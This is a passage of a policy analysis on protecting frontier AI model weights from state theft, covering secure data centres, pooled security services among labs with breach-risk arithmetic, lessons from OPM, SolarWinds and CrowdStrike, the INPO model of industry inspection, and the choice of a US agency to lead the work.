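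The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) also covers construction. It gave officials 90 days to write a roadmap for computing that includes high-security AI facilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary. It gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure advanced AI. The first deadline passed on 3 September, and there seems to be no public roadmap. The memorandum is about AI for national security agencies, so the facilities would probably serve those agencies first. A lab that wanted to store its own unreleased model there might have to wait.

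Congress has provided much less than the $20 billion Nevo's plan would need. CSIS notes that a 2025 law gave the Department of Energy $150 million to develop AI models with industry. That is less than 1% of what the plan would need, and the money is not for secure buildings.

The department has also offered federal land to private data-centre developers. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that NNSA chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. As of 27 August the lease was not final, and the Wilson Center found no completed data centres that it could credit to the plan. This arrangement is the reverse of Nevo's, since the government would own the land and a company would own the computers. A guarded site already provides some physical security, but its perimeter fence does not protect against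 leaked signals or a dishonest technician.

The national laboratories are adding AI computers quickly. According to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025), Argonne National Laboratory agreed with Nvidia and Oracle to install one system with 100,000 chips and another with 10,000. The Department of Energy planned to have another cluster running at Oak Ridge in early 2026. The larger Argonne system would be big enough to train a capable model, but these computers are meant for scientists to use, not for storing companies' weights securely.

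A commercial plan comes closer to what a lab could use. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents chips to the biggest AI labs, and the defence contractor Leidos announced that they would offer an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret intelligence. CoreWeave intends the cloud for both training and running models. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) explains that clearance is scarcer than chips, and that Leidos will handle the accreditation. The customers are intelligence and defence agencies, but if the plan works, CoreWeave will be one of the few companies that know how to run both a lab's ordinary cluster and an accredited one.

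Australia agreed in 2024 to spend at least A$2 billion on a cloud from Amazon for top-secret data, and expected its three data centres to open by 2027. The European Union plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, mainly to give European developers more computing power. Neither project is meant to protect a private lab's weights from the most capable states. No government seems to have publicly funded a site built to SL5, and there is no public evidence that any existing AI data centre meets SL4.

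### Which copies could live there

A lab that sells access to its models has many copies of the weights, and a secure site would suit some of those copies much better than others.

| Copy | Could it stay at the site? |
|---|---|
| Snapshots saved during pretraining | Only at a full site, where the lab trains the model |
| Finished model awaiting release | Yes, even at a pilot |
| Model that the lab uses only for its own research | Yes, if the site has enough chips |
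| Version without safety training | Yes, since few people need it |
| Copies that serve the public | Probably not at SL5 |

The limit on outgoing data explains the last row. Suppose a popular service writes 100 million tokens a second, which is 400 megabytes a second at four bytes a token. A link with that capacity could carry out a two-terabyte file in 83 minutes, or in 14 hours if thieves disguised it as a tenth of the traffic. Spreading the service over 20 secure sites would reduce the capacity of each link, but thieves inside all of them could take a different twentieth of the file from each in the same time.

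For internal use, the lab can save bandwidth by doing more work inside the secure data centre. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's long chains of reasoning from its answers and sending out only summaries of results. A very capable model inside could also plan experiments for weaker models outside to carry out.

The site would therefore protect a model mostly between the end of training and its release. If the lab uses the model privately for four months and then sells access to it from ordinary data centres, the model gets four months of strong protection. That may be the most valuable period, especially if the model is speeding up the lab's research. The lab could extend this period by keeping its largest model inside and selling access to a smaller one trained on the larger one's answers.

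### What researchers would lose

In *Security*, a talk about data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) doubted that leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside the machines. The later SL5 draft tries to solve this by allowing secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, with encrypted links to the data centre. Researchers would work in a shielded office without their phones but could live where they do now. This depends on the links withstanding attack by a top state, which the draft treats as an open question.

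The rules on code would hinder researchers more. Researchers now often change a few lines, run them against the model and see the result within minutes. In a weight enclave, they would first have to send the code for testing and signing. If approval takes two hours, someone who used to try 20 small changes in an eight-hour day could try only four in sequence. Researchers could make up some of the difference by submitting several versions at once, but not when each change depends on the result of the previous one.

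Much research would avoid this delay. In the draft's outer network, people and AI systems could run experimental code that nobody has fully reviewed, as long as it stays in a confined environment and has no direct access to the protected weights. Tests on small models could therefore continue almost as before. Work that reads the largest model's internal activity would still be delayed. Some of that work is safety research, and a lab might reasonably give those researchers their own reviewers so that they don't have to wait behind routine engineering work.

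Thiergart also warned that the strict division of information common in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity far too much. Someone who can't learn what another team is doing may repeat its mistakes. A lab could limit this loss by restricting access to research ideas less tightly than access to weights, but the ideas would then be easier to steal.

### Rivals behind one fence

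Labs could share the fence, guards, power supply and chip inspectors without learning much about each other. Anything else they share needs more care. Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, notes that a Chinese company can rent the server next to its target. A closed site would refuse that customer, but a spy employed by one tenant could try to attack another from a neighbouring server.

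Labs that took turns on the same chips would have to trust that none of their data remained in memory and that the previous user had not altered the firmware. Separate halls with separate chips, storage and networks would avoid most of these risks, but would leave one lab's chips idle while another needed more. The networks that administrators use should also be separate. Each server has a small management computer through which an administrator can control the machine even when its main processor is off, and Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers threats to these computers. An intruder who got into a single network connecting all of them could reach every lab's servers.

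Each lab would hold its own encryption keys, so the operator could run the building without being able to read the weights. When parts broke, a site technician could replace them while an employee of the lab watched, and the two could shred failed disks inside the hall.

The weapons laboratories are some evidence that rivals can share machines. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have competed over bomb designs since the 1950s, and both use Venado. But they answer to the same agency, which can order them to cooperate. Sandia Lab News (2025) describes a prototype the two labs built with Sandia to train one AI model on data held at separate sites. It uses federated learning, in which each site typically trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. AI labs do not want to build a joint frontier model, but they might use this method to train a shared intrusion detector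 without handing over their logs. The changes they share can still reveal something about the data.

A shared data centre's power and cooling readings would show when a lab starts a large training run, roughly how many chips it is using and when it stops. The operator can hide one lab's readings from the others, but its own engineers need them to keep the machines from overheating. The engineers' contracts could bar them from working for any tenant for a year or two after they leave the operator.

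## What pooling saves and how a pool can fail

Labs that share a monitoring centre or a building operator pay for its work once, but they also give attackers one organisation through which to reach all of them. How much they save depends on how much security work one team can do for everyone, while the danger depends mostly on what access that team has.

### The arithmetic of sharing

Some security work costs about the same whether it protects one lab or ten. An analyst who takes apart a new piece of malware can send the findings to every lab at almost no extra cost. Other measures have to be repeated at every site. Each building needs its own guards and shielded rooms, each lab has to update its own servers, and code reviews slow down each lab's researchers.

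Suppose n labs spend equal amounts on security, and a fraction f of each lab's spending goes to work they could share. If they pool that work, they pay for it once instead of n times, which saves f(1 − 1/n) of their total spending.

To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose ten labs each spend $500 million a year. Each lab saves 36%, or $180 million, if f is 0.4, but only 9%, or $45 million, if f is 0.1. Smaller pools can still get much of the saving. With f at 0.4, two labs save 20% and six save 33%, so a pool could start small and do without a company that the others distrust.

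The formula assumes that serving ten labs costs no more than serving one. That is nearly true of a threat report but not of monitoring, because ten labs produce roughly ten times as many alerts. If each extra member adds half the cost of doing the work alone, the saving falls from 36% to 18%.

No lab seems to have published the figures needed to estimate f, and I can't usefully guess it. But it's fairly clear that much of what SL5 adds, such as isolated networks, special buildings and slower research, is hard to share unless the labs also share a site.

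 The benefit at that level may have less to do with money than with sharing the few people who have fought state intelligence services.

The best public cost data come from a much simpler service, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which sends threat warnings to American state and local governments and sells them security services. MS-ISAC had about 18,000 members when CISA ended a partnership worth $10 million (Route Fifty, *‘It’s not over’*, 2026), or under $600 of federal money per member. That money covered only part of the centre's costs, but it shows how cheaply one team can send the same warning to thousands of organisations, a saving that will never apply to a lab's guards and shielded rooms.

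### Six weeks of waiting

Improving security also takes time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said that one step the company had taken to slow down was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on advancing its models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

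If a new model would add $10 billion a year to a lab's revenue, again an invented figure, launching it six weeks late to finish security work would cost about $1.2 billion. If a shared team helped the lab finish the same work in four weeks, the two weeks saved would be worth about $400 million, more than the $180 million that pooling saved in the earlier example. But rivals can also spend months negotiating a pool.

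Anthropic's real cost from the delay is harder to estimate. Part of the delay was for alignment, and a commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company would use the time and chips for later stages of training other models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, but one day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public 11 days earlier.

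Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants a law that would slow rivals too. It would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

### One breach or ten

To see how pooling changes risk, suppose that each of ten labs has an independent 10% chance of being breached in a given year. The chance that no lab is breached that year is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one is breached is about 65%. The chance that all ten are breached is one in ten billion.

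Now the ten labs form a pool, which cuts each lab's own annual risk of a breach to 4%. But attackers also have a 3% chance each year of compromising the pool, and through it every member. The chance of a year without a breach is the 97% chance that the pool holds times the 66% chance that all ten labs hold, or 64%. The chance of at least one breach therefore falls to about 36%, but the chance that attackers breach all ten labs rises from almost nothing to about 3%.

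For theft, the chance that at least one lab is breached matters more than the chance that all ten are, because a state that steals one frontier model has most of what it wanted. The chance of ten breaches matters more for sabotage, because customers can switch labs if one lab's models turn out to contain a backdoor, but not if all ten labs' models do.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as a few variations show.

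| Each lab's own risk | Risk to the pool | At least one lab breached | All ten breached | Average number of labs breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No pool | 65% | Almost nil | 1.0 |
| 4% | 3% | 36% | 3% | 0.7 |
| 4% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 1.4 |
| 8% | 3% | 58% | 3% | 1.1 |

If the pool cuts each lab's risk to 4%, a theft from at least one lab remains less likely than it was without the pool until the risk to the pool itself reaches 48%. If the pool cuts each lab's risk only to 9%, that threshold falls to about 10%. A pool that does little for its members can therefore make a theft more likely, even if the pool is fairly secure. The auditors' findings about EINSTEIN, the government's network sensors, are a reason not to assume a large benefit.

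A top intelligence service would also work much harder to break into a pool that gives access to ten labs than to break into a single lab, so 3% may be much too low for a pool with deep access.

Assuming that breaches are independent may make pooling look worse for sabotage than it is. Labs already use some of the same cloud companies, contractors and software, so a new attack method may work on several labs. In the extreme case, it works on all ten or none. Without a pool, the chance that at least one lab is breached and the chance that all ten are breached are then both 10%. With the pool, both fall to about 7%. Real labs are somewhere between full independence and this extreme, and nobody outside them can say where.

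### Failures that spread

The US Office of Personnel Management ran background checks for most federal agencies and kept the files together. In 2014 hackers signed in with a contractor's stolen credentials and copied records on about 21.5 million people. The agency discovered the theft in April 2015, and American officials blamed China. Officials had found an earlier intruder in March 2014 and watched it for two months to learn its methods, and during that time a second intruder got in unnoticed.

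The CIA reportedly kept its own officers' files elsewhere, which limited the damage. But a spy agency that knew who worked at an American embassy could look for people whose files were missing, and the CIA reportedly withdrew some officers from Beijing as a precaution. A shared register of vetted AI staff would be a similar but smaller target. Unlike a stolen password, details such as an engineer's relatives in China or history of debt can't be changed after a theft.

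In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence put a backdoor into updates for Orion, a program that many organisations used to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the updates in 2020. The attackers had limited time, so they went further into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, well under 1% of those customers. Attackers who compromised a supplier to ten AI labs could thoroughly pursue all ten.

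FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, discovered the attack after noticing that someone had registered a new phone to an employee's account. Its warning let the other customers search their own networks. So one victim can protect thousands of others if it still watches its own systems and is willing to admit a breach.

A shared security provider can disable its customers' computers by mistake, without any attacker. CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for intruders and runs deep inside the operating system so that attackers can't easily switch it off. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. A similar mistake by a provider shared among AI labs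 could stop training at several of them on the same morning and leave them without monitoring while they recovered.

The personnel agency lost files it held. SolarWinds and CrowdStrike did damage inside their customers' networks because customers let them install software. If attackers compromised a pool that can only read its members' logs, they would learn a great deal but would still need another way to reach the weights.

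### Members who do too little

Shared security invites free riding, in which a company benefits from work that others do or pay for. For example, an investigation might cost $2 million and be worth $1 million to each of ten labs. No lab would pay for it alone, although the group would gain $8 million. If the labs split the bill, each would pay $200,000 and gain $800,000 after its share of the cost.

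A pool can raise money fairly easily by charging fees. Getting members to share information is harder, because a lab can pay on time and never report an intrusion. The pool could lower fees for labs that send useful reports, but someone would have to judge which reports were useful, or labs would submit trivial findings to get the discount.

The MS-ISAC deliberately allows some free riding. Route Fifty reports that non-paying organisations can still meet other members and see any data the centre generates. This keeps more organisations in contact with the centre, but it also weakens their reason to pay. AI labs would probably choose stricter terms, since the pool would have only half a dozen members, all rich enough to afford dues.

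A protected lab may also take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers worry, for example, that customers with theft cover will stop locking their doors. In the example with ten labs, the pool cut each lab's own risk to 4%. If the labs respond by shrinking their own teams and that risk rises to 7%, the chance of at least one breach rises from 36% to 53%.

A lab in a pool can reasonably do less of some security work itself, because the purpose of a pool is to avoid duplicate work. But a lab may assume that the pool is doing work that nobody is doing, as the agency in CISA's 2023 test did with its domain lookups. There is little direct evidence on how often companies cut back in this way. Testing each member with simulated attacks and charging higher fees to labs that fail would help.

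### Providers that shrink

A provider can also fail by losing its staff or money. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since the start of the second Trump administration. Industry leaders and local officials told a senator that the agency had become less responsive. According to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026), CISA's acting director planned to hire 300 people, but the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million and could lead to 900 more layoffs.

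The agency's duties have grown in the meantime. Under a June 2026 executive order, it must help provide infrastructure companies with AI tools for cyber defence. *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), from the advisory firm IANS, recommends that companies find several sources of threat intelligence and stop waiting for federal warnings.

In August 2026 CISA told its regional staff to stop offering six free security assessments. The agency called them redundant questionnaires and pointed companies to a set of general security goals instead. In Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (2026), a former head of CISA's cybersecurity division objects that the goals help a company decide where to look, while the assessments measured how well it was doing. In *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber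 Assessments*, Healey (2026) wants something better to replace the assessments.

A frontier lab would lose little without these assessments, because advisers carried them out by interview and the lab could easily buy similar ones from a private firm. The speed of the change is more worrying. When CISA stopped funding the MS-ISAC in September 2025, CISA (2025) listed its regional advisers and the assessment software among the support that local governments would still receive. Less than a year later, it told the advisers to stop using that software for all six assessments.

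The MS-ISAC had been free for more than 20 years. When it began to charge, many towns couldn't afford the fees, and some states had already passed their budgets for the year. By mid-June 2026 it had 21 states, two territories and about 2,700 local bodies left, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, published by the centre's operator, the Center for Internet Security, reports that membership has passed 5,000. Even by that count, the centre has lost more than 70% of its members.

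Federal rules made the change harder by barring local governments from spending cyber grants on the centre's services. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) explains that in July 2026 officials allowed them to use the grants for individual services but not for memberships that bundle several. The operator has since announced that grants can pay for membership too. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would restore the federal funding.

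It is less clear how much the service has suffered for those who stayed. The operator's assessment, the Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, finds a minimal effect on its threat intelligence, but the operator is also trying to sell memberships. With fewer members, the centre sees fewer networks, so it probably misses some threats. Before the change, 95% of members said losing its services would harm their security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources*. Most then left when they had to pay. Some couldn't afford to stay, while others may have valued the service less than they had said.

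A pool of labs would be more financially stable. In the cost example with f at 0.4, the shareable work costs $200 million a year, or $20 million for each of ten members. If five leave, the other five pay $40 million each, still far less than the $200 million each would spend alone. The greater danger is still to a lab that has dismissed its own analysts, since it might need a year to replace them.

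### Limiting the damage, and the price

Much of the danger comes from putting everything in one place. The pool could keep each lab's logs in a separate store, encrypted with a key that the lab controls, so that an intruder who opens one store can't read the others. Analysts would then have to search the stores one by one and might miss patterns that span several of them. The labs would also pay for more equipment of their own. If these changes lower f from 0.4 to 0.3, the saving falls from 36% to 27%, which costs each lab $45 million a year.

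The pool's staff should have only the access their work requires. Analysts who look for intruders need to read logs, but they don't need accounts that can change a lab's servers, and nobody at the pool needs to read the weights. A lab could open a temporary account for responders during an incident and close it afterwards. Waiting for someone at the lab to approve the account would slow the response, perhaps by an hour if that person is asleep.

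Splitting the labs between two suppliers makes a disaster at all ten much less likely. If each supplier serves five labs and has its own 3% risk, the chance that attackers compromise both is about 0.1%. The chance of at least one breach rises only slightly, from 36% to 37%. But the shareable work now has to be done twice, so with f at 0.4 the saving falls from 36% to 32%, or by $20 million per lab. The suppliers also have to be separate in practice, because two companies that run the same management software in the same cloud could fail together.

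Giving every lab both suppliers would be a mistake if each supplier had deep access. The labs could keep working when one supplier failed, but thieves could get in through either one, and the chance of a compromise that exposed all ten labs would double to about 6%.

A pool could guard against bad updates by sending each one to a few unimportant machines a day before the rest. That would have confined a fault like CrowdStrike's to a handful of computers, but it would not have caught the SolarWinds backdoor, which could lie dormant for up to two weeks. The delay also leaves most machines without the latest protection for a day, so the labs would need a faster route for emergencies, and attackers would try to use it.

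Finally, each lab should keep enough of its own analysts to run without the pool for a few months, and should practise doing so. If that costs $20 million a year, and the labs also use separate log stores and two suppliers, each lab's annual saving drops from $180 million to $100 million. The ten labs would together give up $800 million a year to cut the chance of simultaneous breaches by about 2.9 percentage points. On these invented figures, the precautions are worth the money if simultaneous breaches would cost more than about $28 billion.

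## Who would run the service, who could join and what labs would give up

Whoever runs a shared security service will learn things about its members that they hide from rivals and from most of their own staff. A lab will therefore want to know who is in charge, who else belongs and what it must hand over. These questions are hardest when the provider is a government. The American government also buys the labs' models, can restrict their export, and has intelligence agencies that want to use them.

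### Four ways to organise it

In their RAND study, Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to make AI companies more secure. They looked at American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards, and sketched how similar arrangements might work for AI.

| Model | Who would run it | What a lab risks by failing | Security | Compliance | Burden on labs |
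|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Fines, a halt to training or release, public naming | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing | Government business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of labs | Its certificate and its reputation | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
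| Voluntary collaboration | Existing agencies | Nothing | Low | Low | Low |

Shared services could accompany any of the four. Under mandatory standards, for instance, NSA or CISA teams could carry out the attack tests and report the results to the regulator.

The ratings are judgements by Mitch and colleagues, who found too little public data on how secure companies are under existing schemes to tell which kind of scheme works best. They interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked at AI labs. They also describe the burden of industry certification as light in one table and moderate in another.

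The "high" rating for security also needs qualifying, because the standards sketched for the mandatory model aim at roughly SL3 and SL4. A lab could meet them and still be unable to stop a priority operation by a top state. The federal-use model calls for SL5, but only where an AI model handles Secret or Top Secret data.

The record of the existing schemes is more informative than the ratings. NERC, the electricity industry's body, relied on voluntary rules for years, and some utilities didn't fully follow them. NERC asked for stronger powers, and in 2005 Congress let it penalise utilities. But legal powers achieve little without staff. The federal health department's team of data protection investigators shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. The office that approves cloud services for federal agencies worked so slowly that some agencies used unapproved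 ones. In the payment-card industry, some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the best working example of industry self-inspection. American reactor operators founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every operator of a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it.

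About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some work for INPO, and others are engineers and managers on loan from other companies' plants. They watch crews at work, interview people and compare what they see with standards that go beyond the legal minimum. They grade the plant from 1 (the best) to 5, and its managers have to fix the problems before the next visit.

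INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives have traditionally learned one another's at a private annual meeting. The operators' mutual insurance company also considers the grades when it sets premiums. If all this fails, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine an operator or shut a plant.

The regulator's power seems to matter a great deal. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's directors that their managers were to blame, and the company's top executives soon left.

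American reactors ran at under 60% of their capacity in 1980 and at about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO accounts for only part of the improvement, because the NRC also tightened its rules and specialist companies bought many of the plants. The inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught, where acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

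AI labs in a similar body would start with weaker incentives to cooperate. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators believed that another accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other". A theft from one lab wouldn't obviously hurt the others' business, unless the government responded with rules for all of them. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were also local monopolies, so they had little to lose by showing a visiting engineer how they worked. Labs could hardly let a rival's engineers tour their training clusters, so they would need permanent inspectors who agreed not to join a lab for a year or two after leaving.

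Insurance would help less as well. A policy covers the company's own loss, so premiums would ignore the harm to everyone else.

RAND's medium-low rating applies to a consortium with no regulator backing it. INPO's record suggests that the same consortium could do considerably better if a regulator backed it.

### Who gets in

Under RAND's illustrative rules for the mandatory scheme, a developer's obligations would depend on how many arithmetic operations it used to train a model. Above 10^26 operations, a developer would need a plan to resist state attackers, regular audits and government tests that simulate attacks. Between 10^23 and 10^26, it would have to meet basic standards and have a yearly audit. Below 10^23, it would register its models and certify its own compliance.

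RAND's compute thresholds already look wrong. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. They would fall in RAND's middle tier, along with GPT-3, a 2020 model that took about 3 × 10^23. A commenter under backslashN's Shortform (2026), an online post about the disclosure, points out that Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded 10^26. The top tier would then cover Anthropic, but perhaps for only one or two of its models.

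A fixed computing threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. RAND's threshold could therefore miss some of today's best models and later cover many mediocre ones.

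*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to decide which models officials should examine more closely. Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs use it to agree when to slow down. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. A direct test of what the model can do seems a better basis for membership, though a thief can copy the weights before testing is finished.

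A voluntary pool can avoid most of this by admitting companies instead of classifying models. Admission then depends only on whether a company holds weights that a strong state would want to steal.

Extra members add little to each lab's savings, so money is a weak reason to admit small labs. A small lab with poor security could also leak the pool's warnings to attackers. But excluding it would leave thieves an easier target, and a pool of market leaders that shuts out a challenger could face an antitrust case. The pool could send basic warnings to everyone, charge fees in proportion to revenue, and open its more sensitive work to companies that have passed an attack test.

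Cloud providers should join because they hold weights and can see traffic that no lab sees. RAND's mandatory model applies to developers, so a cloud company that only stores another firm's weights could fall outside it. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, so their security teams would have to withhold what they learn in the pool from colleagues who build competing products.

Labs in allied countries could join through their own governments. NSA already shares intelligence closely with Britain's GCHQ, which could pass a warning to Google DeepMind in London. A French lab such as Mistral would probably get less intelligence, since France is outside the small group of English-speaking countries that share most freely. Peer inspection is easier to do across borders because it doesn't require sharing intelligence. After Chernobyl, for example, the world's nuclear operators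 founded an association that reviews plants in many countries.

### Choosing a lead agency

Mitch and colleagues want one federal agency, either existing or new, to handle the government's dealings with the labs.

| Candidate | What it would bring | Why labs might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Secret knowledge of foreign hackers; staff who can test the best models | It also spies, collects software flaws and wants the models for itself |
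| CISA | A civilian mission; practice at handling incident reports | It has lost almost a third of its staff |
| CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre | Experience with unreleased models; agreements with every major American lab | It has no permanent legal basis, and its work concerns models more than networks |
| A new body | A mandate and safeguards written for this job | It needs a law, and years to hire people |

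NSA has the strongest case for running the service based on ability. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them. The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), also favours NSA. Austin and Barsky (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, write that the order gives NSA and the Treasury central roles in overseeing AI.

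CAISI has the best working relationship with the labs. By May 2026 it had assessed more than 40 models, sometimes with their safety restrictions reduced so that it could look for dangerous abilities, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). But White House officials forced out one director, Collin Burns, after four days because they objected to Burns's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. Burns had worked at both companies and had given up Anthropic shares to take the job. A lab on bad terms with the White House might reasonably doubt that CAISI can treat it fairly.

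RAND's mandatory model would turn CAISI into a regulator under a five-member board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. This would give CAISI a firmer legal basis, but it would also make it a poor choice to run the protective services, because labs will share less information with an agency that can fine them.

The most workable arrangement is probably a civilian office that deals with the labs every day, while NSA and the FBI supply it with intelligence and testers. Britain has something similar, except that its National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so one director oversees both spying and defence. In 2013 a panel advising President Obama recommended making NSA's defensive arm a separate agency. NSA instead merged its defensive and spying branches in 2016, then created a new directorate for defence in 2019.

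### The full price

The services differ greatly in what they ask of a lab, and each can come in a mild or a demanding version.

| What the lab gives | Mild version | Demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Voluntary, without the lab's name | Serious incidents within 72 hours; a summary of lesser ones every quarter |
| Logs | Outside addresses and domain lookups | Storage logs, job schedules and the names of people who can reach the weights |
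| Inspections | Self-assessment | Site visits and interviews with engineers and executives |
| Attack tests | A purple-team exercise on request | Regular tests, with 30 days to fix critical faults and 90 for moderate ones |
| Staff | Name checks for people near the weights | Clearances, which would move most foreign staff to other work |
| Investors | Disclosure of foreign stakes | Loss of votes or board seats |
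| Unreleased models | Access through the lab's own service | A copy of the weights in government hands |
| Researchers' time | Occasional meetings and repairs | Isolated networks, code approval and a limit on outgoing data |

A lab can take the mild version of one service without accepting the demanding version of another, and Feith's graduated partnership relies on that.

Labs would give up more through delays and lost control than through membership fees, which are $20 million a year for each lab in the earlier example. Waiting 30 days to release a model that would add $10 billion a year would cost a lab about $820 million, if it was otherwise ready to launch.

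The fines in RAND's sketch are small compared with a large lab's revenue. A moderate violation, such as reporting an incident late, would cost at most $500,000, which a lab earning $40 billion a year takes in in less than seven minutes. Critical violations start at $10 million and could add $5 million a day, with total fines capped at perhaps 2% of yearly revenue. At that rate, the same lab would reach its $800 million cap after about five months. A lab might choose to pay the fines, so the power to halt training or release is more likely to change its behaviour.

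### Customer, regulator and spy service

A lab might hesitate to share its secrets with the American government after the government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to SecureWorld, Anthropic had refused to lower its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the label "Orwellian". The dispute also hurt the government, because parts of NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

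The executive order followed on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers. The decision is based on secret tests of the models' hacking ability. Participation is voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as saying that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, still thought that parts of the order, including the secret benchmarks and the government-managed review period, could support more than a voluntary scheme.

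Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

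The disclaimer in the order therefore protected labs much less than it seemed to, because it limited only one section of the order and left the government's older powers in place. A lab that joined the voluntary programme could still receive a letter like Anthropic's.

NSA also wants the models for its own work. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was seeking "access to all the models" (Bennet 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). He wouldn't say whether any developer had given NSA a model before release. NSA could get access in several ways, such as using a service that the lab hosts or running the model inside a government facility. With hosted access, the lab keeps the only copy but can see what NSA asks, which NSA is unlikely to accept for intelligence work. Running a copy inside a government facility keeps NSA's questions private but creates another place from which the weights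 could be stolen.

### The December report, and both sides' reasons

On 6 December VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all did. VandeHei also reported that NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

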